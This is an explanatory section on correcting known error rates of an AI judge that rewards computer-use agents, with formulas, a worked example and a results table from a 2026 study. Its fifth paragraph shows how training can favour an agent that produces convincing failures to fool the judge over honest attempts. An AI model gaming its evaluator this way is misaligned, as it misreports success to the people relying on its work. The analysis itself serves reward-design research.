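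### Subtracting known error rates

When feedback is a yes or no, a designer can measure how often it is wrong and adjust the reward. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, did this for agents that operate desktop programs. After each attempt, an AI model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task. Its answer, j, was 1 for yes and 0 for no.

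If m is the share of successes that the judge misses and w is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, its average answer is w after a failure and 1 − m after a success. The corrected reward is

(j − w) / (1 − m − w)

Suppose the judge misses 10 per cent of successes and accepts 20 per cent of failures. The correction then scores a "yes" as 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 and a "no" as −0.2 / 0.7 = −0.29. After a success, the average score is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1. After a failure, it is 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0. The correction works only if the judge says yes more often after successes than after failures, so that the denominator is positive.

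Sumyk and Kosovan trained agents on three operating systems, using either one agent for all three or a separate agent for each. The table shows the share of test tasks the agents completed.

| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent, raw answers | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent, corrected reward | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
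| Separate agents, raw answers | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate agents, corrected reward | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction helped in every comparison, by an average of 5.1 percentage points for separate agents, but the reason is unclear. If the error rates are the same for every task and every action, the correction only shifts and stretches the reward, so the same action still has the highest average reward. The benefit may have come from the new scale of the rewards, which can affect how well the training algorithm works. The published table gives no measure of variation between training runs.

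A correction that uses fixed error rates can't remove the bias if some failures fool the judge more often than others. Suppose the judge accepts 60 per cent of failures that look like successes but only 5 per cent of obvious ones. An agent can either produce a convincing failure every time or make an honest attempt that succeeds half the time and otherwise fails obviously. With the same correction as before, the convincing failure gets an average reward of (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.57. The honest attempt gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.39, so training still favours the convincing failure. Human judges who are wrong only about distant consequences would cause the same problem, because their error rate depends on the action. A designer could estimate separate rates for different kinds of task or action, but would need enough examples of each.

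The correction also increases random variation, because dividing by 1 − m − w multiplies the variance by 1 / (1 − m − w)². In the example, the variance doubles. If the judge missed 45 per cent of successes and accepted 45 per cent of failures, the variance would be a hundred times as high, and small errors in the estimated rates would matter much more. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest limiting the size of the corrected reward in such cases, or letting the judge decline to answer when it is unsure.

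To measure the error rates, the researchers set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks and used labels recording whether the agent had really succeeded. For desktop tasks, someone can check this soon after the attempt. For personal advice, a designer might have to wait weeks for the outcome of each case. Meanwhile, training changes what the agent does, so the error rates may be out of date by the time the labels arrive.
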